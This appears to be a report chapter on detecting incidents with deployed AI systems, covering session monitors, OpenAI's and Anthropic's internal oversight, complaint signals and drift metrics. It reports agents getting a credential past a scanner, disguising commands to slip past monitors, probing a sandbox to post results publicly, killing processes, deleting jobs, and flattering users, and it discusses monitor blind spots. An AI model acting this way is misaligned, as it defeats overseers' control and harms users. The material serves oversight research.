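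Agents sometimes state that they intend to evade a control. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. A scanner blocked its first attempt because it detected a login credential. The model then found a way to get the credential past the scanner and stated this purpose both to the user and in its reasoning, so a monitor that read the reasoning would have had very little to infer.

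However, a monitor that relies on a model's own account of what it is doing can be misled, and training can make this more likely. Anthropic found that it had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for their written reasoning in a fraction of its training runs. It tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its actual reasoning. A model's actions are stronger evidence than its written reasoning, so a monitor should be able to raise an alert based on actions alone.

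The other objection is cost, and it is even stronger for checks on whole sessions. An operator can save money by running the large model on only part of the traffic.

### Checks on a whole session

Step 4 looks like routine maintenance to anyone who has not seen step 2. A detector that reads the whole session can connect the refusal with the agent's later use of the same records by another route, even if the agent never wrote down its reason. If the detector runs between steps, it can stop the session before the agent copies the records.

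The amount of computation depends heavily on how often the monitor runs. Suppose a session has 200 steps of 500 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). If the monitor reads the session once, at the end, it processes 100,000 tokens. If it rereads everything so far after every step, it processes about 10 million, because it reads the first step 200 times, the second 199 times, and so on. Checking every 20 steps takes 550,000 tokens, but the agent may take up to 19 more steps after a bad one before the next check. Developers can reduce the computation by reusing results for text the monitor has already processed, or by running a full check only when a simple rule triggers it. A blocked connection, as in step 2, would be a sensible trigger.

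Even this detector covers only one session. If a second agent finds the customer records in the working folder the next day and sends them to a supplier, each session may look normal on its own. And if the colleague gave permission over the phone, the detector has no record of it, so its alert would be a false alarm.

### How OpenAI monitors its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored the coding agents its staff used. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (IT Brief UK, 2026) reports that the system reviewed sessions after they ended and looked for behaviour that conflicted with the user's intent or the company's security and compliance rules. The monitor, a language model called GPT-5.4 Thinking, read the agent's tool use and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. OpenAI said that the more severe cases reached human reviewers within 30 minutes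 and that the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

The monitor found agents that disguised commands to get them past other monitors, called other versions of themselves to get around restrictions, and tried to upload files to the public internet. After receiving hundreds of automated messages asking for the time, one agent began writing its own instructions into the conversation, including one to delete the user's login keys. OpenAI attributed this behaviour to extreme confusion. The company said it had not detected any real case of sabotage, scheming or deliberate underperformance.

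That last result depends on the monitor's recall, which is hard to measure. The monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, and more, but this is a fairly easy test because employees report what they happen to notice. The monitor may also share the blind spots of agents built on a similar model, and a scheming model might cover for a copy of itself. A researcher on the project agreed that this was a concern and said that OpenAI checks each session several times with different monitors, including older models.

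Thirty minutes is quick for a human review, but the review cannot start until the session ends. If an agent does something harmful ten minutes into a six-hour session, the alert may reach a person more than six hours after the act. This delay hardly matters for a short coding task, but when an agent works for days, review after the session does more to document harm than to prevent it.

In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model it had been using that was designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one test, the model was supposed to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for results on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in its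 sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. It found one and posted the results publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries.

A monitor running during the session could have had most of an hour to notice the attempts to get out, while a review at the end could not have recalled the results. After this and other incidents, OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that checks the trajectory, the full sequence of actions so far, for signs that the model is bypassing a limit set by the user or by the company's safety rules. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm is false.

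OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. Some of the misses are more worrying than that rating suggests. In one, the model tried and failed to access other employees' computing environments for no good reason. In another, it ran a command to kill every process it had permission to stop on the machine, and the command did no damage only because it timed out. Both incidents ended mildly, but a monitor that has to act before the outcome is known cannot rely on the outcome being mild.

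### What Anthropic monitors

On 31 August 2026, after its models had broken into outside organisations during tests, Anthropic announced a real-time classifier for its test environments. The classifier is designed to detect when a model probes its environment aggressively, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. When it flags such an attempt, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for high-risk training environments. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to avoid detection, so Anthropic modified the training version to try to avoid creating that incentive.

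Anthropic also ran automated monitors over the transcripts of recent internal tests. The monitors detected no case in which a model broke through the sandbox to reach outside resources. They did detect faulty configurations that models had used, but none had led to an outside breach. The company says that before July it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally checked only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

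Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026, which covers events up to 15 July, shows how much of the company's other internal traffic the offline monitors read. The blogger thezvi quotes the description at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and a cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), gives the same figures. One monitor uses Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only what the model wrote, while the other uses Claude Opus 4.8 and also reads the prompts. A "scaffold" is the software that connects a model to its tools and runs it step by step.

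| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning, from the most common agent scaffolds | Output | All |
| Other outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Tool calls that might have a significant effect, from the most common coding scaffolds | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
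| All traffic, as an extra sample | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |
| Anything the output-only monitor flags | Prompt and output | All |

These rates apply to most internal users, and the monitors skip some non-coding uses. A second stage removes common false alarms and summarises the rest, and researchers then read about 50 trajectories a week. In August, after the period these figures cover, the company extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of agents.

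A low sampling rate matters less if misbehaviour is spread over many steps. If a monitor picks each step independently with probability p, its chance of picking at least one of n bad steps is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a 25% sampling rate, ten bad steps give a 94% chance. At 0.2%, 100 bad steps give only an 18% chance, and it takes about 500 to reach 63%. Even then, the monitor may have picked only one bad step, and a single step may look innocent, as step 4 in the shop example shows. Sampling can reveal that a model misbehaves repeatedly, because later instances can also be sampled, but it is a poor way to catch a particular incident in time to stop it.

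Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently aware AI could predict some of the gaps in the monitoring, and that there are simple ways to disable it. It left the details out of the public version, partly to keep them out of future training data. Its models did not identify these weaknesses when researchers asked them to guess the most important ones. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system and found several new vulnerabilities, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. thezvi objects to leaving any kind of step entirely unchecked, however harmless it seems, and suggests giving every output a small random chance of review. This seems right and would take few resources, although a very low rate of review would do more to deter or discover a pattern than to stop a single act.

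The system did not cover some agents. One Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company neither logged nor monitored offline, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off. One of these deleted a large number of computing jobs, and without monitoring to provide an early warning, the company found out from the damage. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists.

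### Eleven months without the classifiers

The same Risk Report disclosed a larger gap. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic from its human-feedback platforms, where people talk to models and rate their answers to help improve the models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had access through outside vendors and produced around 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. The vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic concedes that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it worries about.

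The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Reviewers therefore received no alerts from this traffic, just as they would have if the classifiers had been running and found nothing to flag.

Counting alerts might have revealed the problem. Some people on these platforms were red-teamers, whose job was to try to get harmful answers out of the models. Their conversations should have set off the classifiers regularly, so the complete absence of alerts from that source was a warning sign. An operator can look for such gaps by comparing the number of alerts from each source of traffic with the number it expects. It can also periodically send a known harmful test message through every route and check that an alert arrives.

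After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, working on the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

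Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short, and real progress towards a weapon would take sustained help over weeks. The argument is reasonable, but elsewhere in the same Risk Report the company argues for keeping customers' data longer because weapons development may consist of many requests that look harmless one at a time. If so, a search for individually alarming messages could miss someone who had spread the work over many short chats. Reading each person's conversations together would be a better test.

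The review was possible only because the setting had not deleted the transcripts as well. Anthropic's previous Risk Report, in February, had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk, and the company now thinks it more likely that it has similar gaps it doesn't know about. Other developers may well have them too. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

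### What stays out of view

Both companies were monitoring their own staff, contractors and tests, on systems they controlled. An agent that a customer runs is harder to monitor because the evidence is often incomplete or spread across several organisations.

Missing logs are the most basic limit. To find out why an incident happened, an investigator needs to know what the user asked, what the agent did, and how its task or permissions changed. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the company deploying a system may not be able to monitor some of this sufficiently, including what users put into a conversation, and that the memory systems of current agents may not support tracing and investigation well enough. Inconsistent logs are also a problem. If one log gives the time of a request and another gives only the time the session closed, a monitor may be unable to tell whether the agent opened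 the backup before or after the shop refused it access.

Even complete logs may be split between organisations. In the shop's case, the model provider has the prompts and outputs, the shop knows which databases are off limits, and a cloud company may hold the record of who opened the backup. The provider could see the agent use a password without knowing that it had no right to, while the shop could see what looked like a colleague's ordinary login without knowing that an agent was behind it. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single organisation can see every possible sign of harm and that thorough detection needs several to take part. If the provider and the shop shared an identifier for each agent session, the shop could match the login with the provider's record.

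Providers also have reasons to hold evidence back. Anthropic's models by default give users a summary of their reasoning instead of the full text, which makes it harder for a competitor to train a copy on it. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, a smaller model also shortens much of the text that Fable 5, one of the company's newer models, writes between tool calls. This is a sensible protection against copying, but a customer's monitor has to work from the shortened version, which may omit the sentence that would have explained step 4.

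With open models, the developer has no traffic to check. Whoever runs the model can install a monitor, but a person who intends harm can leave it out. The remaining evidence is on the systems the agent contacts, such as a website's access logs or a bank's payment records. More thorough monitoring by the large developers does not detect these cases, and it could push some malicious users towards open models.

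Automated monitors miss a good deal even on systems that companies run themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those incidents arose in running a cloud service and may be quite unlike an agent misusing a password, so the figure does not estimate how many agent incidents monitors miss. For some harms spread thinly over many people, the only signal may be a report from somebody affected.

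Better coverage usually means that a person or model reads more of what users write. People give AI systems medical questions, legal documents and company secrets, and an agent's transcript may also contain messages from third parties who never agreed to use AI. Sidhu and colleagues note that logging user data raises privacy concerns even when organisations replace names with codes or combine records, because attackers can sometimes work out who the people are. The logs are also a target for theft, since they contain everything the monitor reads.

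Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, including data from customers who had chosen to have nothing kept. It argues that it needs to compare requests over time. It has seen attackers use a customer's stolen account or access key against that customer, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking at many requests together. In such cases, the monitoring may benefit the customer. But a hospital or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outside company would keep their data, and Anthropic expects that some heavily regulated customers could leave, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*.

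Detectors that take fewer resources to run are also less intrusive. A spending limit needs only the amount of a payment, and a classifier can score a message as it passes without anyone storing it. Checking a whole session requires a record of that session, and comparing sessions requires weeks of records. An operator can reduce the intrusion by storing only the actions and not the conversation, deleting unflagged records early, or letting people read only what an automated monitor has flagged. Each of these measures limits what people can later review. For eleven months, nothing on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms could flag a transcript, so deleting every unflagged transcript would have meant deleting all of them from that period.

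## Flagging incidents from user feedback and complaints

Complaints give an operator information that its own records lack. When an online shop's AI assistant refuses a refund, for example, the log entry looks the same whether the refusal was right or wrong, but the customer can tell because she has the receipt. A sudden rise in complaints can serve as an alarm, but somebody has usually had a bad experience by then, so it can limit harm or prevent a repeat but seldom stop the first harmful act.

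### How complaints become an alarm

Most companies already have user feedback they can use to flag incidents, including thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, support tickets and public posts. Ratings are plentiful but rarely come with a reason. Support tickets usually explain the problem, but fewer people submit them because writing one takes effort. Public posts can come from people who aren't customers, such as someone who received an odd email from a customer's AI agent, but the company often can't match a post to a log.

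Turning this material into an alarm takes four steps:

1. Collect the complaints and record the date, model version and platform for each.
2. Merge duplicates and group the rest by topic, usually with a classifier or a language model.
3. Compare each topic's count with its normal level. Counting complaints per 10,000 conversations keeps ordinary growth from looking like a fault.
4. Send any topic that has surged to a person, with a sample of the complaints.

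If the shop normally gets ten complaints a day about refused refunds and one day gets thirty, a reviewer can read a few, check the claims against the shop's policy and decide whether the assistant is at fault.

A topic as broad as "bad answers" hides a new problem among hundreds of ordinary complaints, while very narrow topics split one problem into groups too small to notice. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with reports of suspected side effects. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) favours the second most detailed level of a standard medical vocabulary, and suggests combining terms that someone reporting a single case might not be able to tell apart. By the same reasoning, "it flatters me" and "it agrees with everything I say" belong in one topic.

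The agency also notes that there is only limited research on how well alarms based on rising counts perform. More evidence supports a method that compares products with one another.

### The proportional reporting ratio

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) measures whether a problem makes up an unusually large share of the complaints about one product. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, developed it on the UK's database of suspected side effects. For a new version of an AI model, the operator divides the share of that version's complaints that name the problem by the same share for all other versions. Suppose the problem is flattery:

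| | Complaints that mention flattery | All complaints | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| Other versions | 50 | 10,000 | 0.5% |

PRR = (30 / 1,000) / (50 / 10,000) = 6

Small counts can produce a high ratio by chance, so Evans and colleagues required at least 3 cases, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what they would be if the problem made up the same share of both groups of complaints. In the example, the new version would have about 7 complaints about flattery if the shares were equal, but it has 30, and chi-squared is about 79.

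A later test by the European Medicines Agency required three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the ratio that lay entirely above 1. In the example, the interval starts at 3.8. If only 3 of 100 complaints about the new version had mentioned flattery, the ratio would still be 6, but the interval would start at 1.9 because there would be less evidence. To reduce false alarms, the agency recommends requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, which could miss side effects that a drug makes only slightly more common.

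A company with 200 topics and 10 model versions must calculate 2,000 ratios each time, and some will look high by chance. *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* applies the method to antibiotics in Japan. It keeps the 2001 criteria but adds a statistical correction for making many comparisons.

The European Medicines Agency's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested whether the ratio would have given earlier warnings when applied to old reports. Between September 2003 and March 2007, 405 important side effects were added to the official information on 191 products. The ratio would have flagged 217 of them (54%) an average of 2.45 years before the usual methods did. It flagged 79 later than the usual methods and missed 109 during the study period. Staff would have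 had to assess about seven signals for each one that gave an earlier warning.

That is a good result for drug safety, where the usual methods can take years. The evidence is less useful for judging whether the ratio would help with an AI fault that lasts a week. Researchers have mostly validated these methods with monthly checks, although the agency says regulators have checked more often during intensive vaccination campaigns. An AI company would probably need to check daily or hourly, with far fewer complaints in each period.

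### What the ratio cannot show

Above all, the ratio doesn't show how common a problem is. Suppose the new version handled 5 million conversations and the others 10 million. People would then have complained about flattery at nearly the same rate, in 6 of every million conversations with the new version and 5 of every million with the others. The ratio would still be 6, because the new version drew far fewer complaints about everything else. If the new version had handled only 1 million conversations, complaints about flattery would have been six times as frequent with it as with the others.

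A developer usually knows how many conversations each version handled, so it can calculate complaints per conversation and should generally prefer that figure. The ratio is more useful to outsiders who don't have conversation counts, such as a regulator or a researcher collecting public posts. Neither figure gives the true frequency of a problem, because most people who experience it may never report it.

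A high ratio doesn't establish a cause either. Evans and colleagues looked into 481 signals for 15 new drugs and found that 70% were known side effects, 13% were probably due to the disease the patients already had, and only 17% needed further evaluation. An AI model's mix of users can cause the same problem. If programmers prefer the new version, complaints about broken code will make up a larger share of its complaints even if it writes better code.

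Other complaints also affect the ratio. If 1,000 people complained about the new version's price, flattery would fall from 3% to 1.5% of its complaints and the ratio from 6 to 3, even though the flattery hadn't changed. If every version began to flatter people at the same time, the ratio would stay near 1. A count of flattery complaints would rise in that case, so it makes sense to use both methods.

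### OpenAI's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how this happened.

User ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. For this update, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during reinforcement learning. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

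The same preference affected the checks before release. OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Its automated tests of behaviour also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results. It later called this the wrong decision.

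The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early use and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Counting from the start of the release, detection took about three days and the full fix about five.

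Containment after five days was probably quick enough to prevent most of the harm. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so a flaw that lasted until the next one might have continued for around ten weeks. If the harm had built up evenly over that time, containment after five days would have prevented 1 − 5/70, or about 93% of it. This is a generous estimate, because OpenAI would very likely have noticed the flaw before the next update. Containment also came too late for anyone who acted on bad advice over the first weekend.

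An alarm based only on thumbs-down ratings might never have gone off, since many people liked the flattering answers. Written complaints are more useful because users can describe the flattery in them. Ratings also become less reliable once a developer trains on them, because the model may learn to get a thumbs-up without giving better answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Developers could keep some feedback out of training, for example by asking a sample of people a week later whether the advice had turned out well and using their answers only for monitoring.

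### Anthropic's three infrastructure faults

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 were harder to find. They came from the systems that run its Claude models, and they lowered the quality of some answers while leaving most unaffected. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes them:

- **Misdirected requests.** From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a coming version that could handle much longer texts. The fault affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it worse, and two days later it affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.
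- **Corrupted text.** From 25 August, a wrong setting sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.
- **Lost words.** Another change in late August exposed a fault in a compiler, software that translates code into machine instructions. The model sometimes failed to consider the most likely next word.

Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports had become more frequent and persistent.

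A hypothetical example suggests why the first fault was so hard to see. Suppose a model handles a million requests a day and normally draws 1,000 complaints, and a misdirected request is five times as likely as any other to cause one. If 0.8% of requests are misdirected, complaints rise to 1,032, which nobody would notice because random variation alone moves the daily count by about 32. If 16% are misdirected, complaints rise to 1,640, and the surge is obvious. Anthropic had 24 days between the start of the fault and the change that made it worse, but the total number of complaints in those days may have contained very little usable evidence.

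Grouping complaints by topic would help more with detecting the corrupted text than the worse answers. Complaints about Thai characters in English answers are normally close to zero, so a few dozen in a day would stand out. A rise in complaints about "worse answers" would be harder to notice because that topic is large and vague and always draws some complaints.

Internal tests did not isolate the faults either. Anthropic says they missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict one another. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the company did not immediately connect them with that day's traffic change. If each complaint had included which server produced the answer, staff could have compared complaints by server and might have found the misdirected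 requests sooner.

Privacy rules slowed the investigation too. Anthropic limits when engineers can read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. A user who reports a bad answer through the product can therefore give engineers the conversation to examine, while a complaint on a public forum may only alert them to the problem.

| Fault | Start | Detection | Fix | Time from start to fix |
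|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 24 April | 27 April | About 29 April | About 5 days |
| Claude: misdirected requests | 5 August | Late August | 4 September, and on all platforms by 18 September | 30 to 44 days |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 August | By 2 September | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: lost words | 25 or 26 August | By 4 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | 9 to 18 days |

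Complaints remained useful after the first fixes. Anthropic had already corrected the compiler problem for one model, Haiku 3.5, when it noticed user reports that suggested the same fault in another, Opus 3. *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices on Anthropic's public status page, credits detailed user reports with helping the company identify and isolate the faults.

### What Microsoft's monitors missed

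The 38.3% figure in the previous section comes from a much larger set of cases. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) examined Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. They found hundreds of thousands of incidents related to generative AI, compared them with incidents in other cloud services, and read a smaller set of severe cases in detail.

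| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people reported | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| Incidents that monitors reported | 61.7% | 86.3% |
| False alarms among people's reports | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| False alarms among monitors' reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |

"People" includes Microsoft's engineers as well as its customers, so the share from customer complaints was smaller than 38.3%. The false-alarm figures are shares of reports, not of all harmless events, so about 93% of people's reports about AI services were genuine, compared with 89% of the monitors' reports. Raw complaints would probably include a larger share of false alarms, because these reports had already become formal incident records.

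Users often found what Chen and colleagues call invalid inference, in which the service returns a bad answer without any technical error. A monitor that checks response times and error codes does not detect this problem. Invalid inference made up 14.5% of the severe incidents. Most of these cases involved poor answers, and the rest involved content filters that let harmful text through or blocked harmless text.

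Bad answers probably don't explain the whole gap, because the other severe incidents involved slow or failing services and failed deployments, which ordinary monitors should be able to detect. Chen and colleagues note that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and that many of their monitors were adapted from tools built for other services. For every 100 incidents that monitors reported, AI services had about 26 different monitors, compared with 74 for other services. Some of the 38.3% therefore reflects immature monitoring, and Microsoft may have reduced it since 2024. Monitors for bad answers are harder to build. Chen and colleagues considered the existing methods, such as asking a model to judge its own answer, too expensive and not fully effective.

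Reports from people also took longer to resolve. Microsoft passed 14.3% of them from one team to another, compared with about 9% of monitors' reports. A monitor's report typically identifies the failing service and often links to a repair guide, whereas a customer may know only that the answers have become strange. Strange answers can come from faulty hardware, a wrong setting, a software bug or the customer's own mistake.

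### Missing and false complaints

To report a harm, someone must notice it, connect it with an AI system and know where to complain. If a screening tool wrongly rejects a job applicant, the applicant may learn only that the employer chose somebody else. People who enjoy a flattering model have little reason to complain, even if it encourages them to do something reckless. Sidhu and colleagues note that little work has been done on how to support voluntary reports from the public, including from people who lack the technical knowledge to describe what went wrong. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless, especially when the people it affects are not its users.

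Complaints can also surge when nothing is wrong. The European Medicines Agency warns that reports can increase suddenly after a product launch, publicity about an unfounded concern, or a scheme that encourages reporting, or because of duplicates. A popular post claiming that a model has become stupid could have a similar effect, because readers may start blaming the model for mistakes they would previously have ignored. A reviewer can check whether the rise began before the post and whether people are also complaining about conversations that predate it.

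Deliberate flooding is harder to handle. Someone with a grudge or a commercial interest could use a language model to write thousands of complaints in different words, and a simple search for duplicates would miss them. Flooding can also hide a real problem, since a mass of complaints about the price would lower the ratio for everything else. An operator can count accounts instead of messages, give more weight to complaints it can match to a real conversation, and look at public posts separately. It should also be wary of withdrawing a model automatically whenever complaints surge, because anyone with enough accounts could then take the model offline.

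## Flagging incidents from performance metrics

Some faults produce no complaints because nobody can see them in a single case. If a hospital's AI model starts to slightly underestimate every patient's risk of sepsis, each doctor sees a plausible number. The fault appears only in figures that combine many cases, such as the average risk score per day. An operator who tracks these figures can detect repeated harm, but a single wrongful act by an agent hardly moves a daily average.

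### What an operator can measure

The most direct metric is the error rate, but calculating it requires knowing the right answers. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy*, a 2025 review, concludes that this makes the error rate better suited to scheduled audits than to real-time monitoring.

It can take a long time to learn whether a prediction was right. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) covers four AI systems in routine use at a large healthcare organisation. One predicted whether patients would go to intensive care, and staff learned the outcome within one to three days. For another, which supports diagnosis in outpatient clinics, confirmation took two to eight weeks. That system made 96,000 predictions in roughly two years, so with an eight-week wait, it would make at least 7,000 predictions between the start of a fault and the return of the first affected outcome. Lenders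 have a harder problem, because a borrower may take a year to default and the lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. A doctor who trusts a sepsis alert may treat the patient early enough to prevent sepsis, and the useful warning then looks like a false alarm in the records. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls such treatments "confounding medical interventions".

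An operator can get some answers sooner by paying experts to check a random sample. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests this for X-rays that an AI system has declared normal and no radiologist would otherwise read. If radiologists check 50 a day and the system is wrong on 1% of them, they will find about seven errors in two weeks. If the error rate doubles, they will find about 14, enough to justify a closer look.

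Averages can hide a fault that affects only some people, as *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) warns. If accuracy falls from 90% to 70% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls only from 90% to 89%.

When the right answers are late or missing, an operator can still track the model's inputs, such as patients' ages and the share of blood tests missing from their records, and its outputs, such as the average risk score or the share of loans it rejects. These figures are available immediately, but a change in them may be harmless.

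Another option is to ask the system the same test questions every day, so that a lasting fall in the score points to a change in the system. If there are 500 questions and the system normally gets 90% right, chance alone gives the daily score a standard deviation (a measure of its usual spread) of up to 1.3 percentage points. A fault affecting 0.8% of requests, the share Anthropic misdirected at first, would lower the score by only 0.7 points even if it ruined every answer it touched. Fixed questions also can't reveal that users have started asking about something new that the system handles badly.

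People's reactions provide further metrics. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking override rates, or how often staff reject the system's advice. For systems that generate text, *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) includes refusal behaviour among the measures of quality. An operator can also count escalations, the cases that the system passes to a person. All of these metrics are easy to collect but ambiguous. For example, a fall in overrides could mean that the advice has improved or that staff have stopped checking it.

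### Does drift monitoring find real degradation?

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in how those data relate to the outcome it predicts. If a hospital opens a maternity ward, its average patient becomes younger, but a model that works equally well at all ages will stay just as accurate. A new treatment, by contrast, can make a model's predictions wrong without changing its inputs.

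Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tested a monitor that doesn't need data on patient outcomes. They used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted death in hospital within two weeks. The monitor used a statistical test to check whether the model's recent outputs differed from those in a reference period by more than chance would explain.

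In 2015 two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test, a blood test for heart damage. The monitor found no shift, although an alarm on the test itself would probably have gone off. The monitor did detect shifts when another hospital changed how often it ordered two other blood tests. Those shifts coincided with worse predictions for several patient groups. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12. AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The monitor found no shift over the pandemic period as a whole, but with a rolling 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave.

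This is decent evidence that output monitoring can find changes that matter. However, the researchers simulated deployment on old records and chose several of the events because they already knew about them, and detecting a known event is easier than noticing an unknown fault. They also used a 5% significance level, so a monitor that ran the test daily would flag about 18 days a year even if nothing had changed, though many of those days would be close together because the windows overlap.

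Kopanitsa's study followed deployed hospital systems for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The table gives each figure before deployment, in the first six months of use, and afterwards.

| System | Wait for outcomes | Calibration slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: sudden deterioration | 1–3 days | 1.01 → 0.88 → 0.71 | 0.82 → 0.81 → 0.78 |
| B: sepsis | 3–14 days | 0.99 → 0.86 → 0.69 | 0.80 → 0.79 → 0.75 |
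| C: outpatient diagnosis | 2–8 weeks | 1.02 → 0.93 → 0.85 | 0.84 → 0.83 → 0.82 |
| D: outcome after a scan | 7–30 days | 1.03 → 0.95 → 0.89 | 0.86 → 0.83 → 0.79 |

A calibration slope of 1 means that predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. Below 1, high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low. In their first six months, Systems A and B still ranked patients almost as well as before, but their risk estimates became less reliable, which matters when staff act on every patient above a fixed risk. An operator who tracked only AUROC, which measures only ranking, would have noticed the problem later.

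Measuring calibration also requires outcomes, so Kopanitsa looked for signs that were available sooner. Missing inputs were consistently linked to worse calibration in all four systems, and late-arriving data in three. Changes in patients' age and other demographics had almost no link, and override rates, available for two systems, had only a weak one. Hospitals might therefore learn more from tracking missing inputs than from tracking patient demographics.

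These associations may not be causal, because missing data and miscalibration both grew gradually over the same months, and two rising trends can be correlated even if neither causes the other. To address this, the study adjusted for time and tested whether missing data came first, but it had only 18 to 24 monthly points per system. It also didn't set an alarm threshold, so it can't show when an alert would have gone out or how many alerts would have been false.

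### The CUSUM chart

To turn a metric into an alarm, an operator has to decide how much change is too much. One high day may be chance, while a small rise that lasts for weeks may be a fault. The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up small daily excesses until the total is too large to ignore:

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + x_t - k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h

- **x_t** is the metric on day t in standardised form: the day's figure minus its normal average, divided by its normal standard deviation. A value of 1 means one standard deviation above normal.
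- **k** is an allowance that the operator subtracts each day so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. It is usually half the rise that the operator wants to detect.
- **S_t** is the running total after day t, starting from S_0 = 0. It can't fall below zero, so a long run of low days can't build up credit that would hide a later fault.
- **h** is the alarm threshold.

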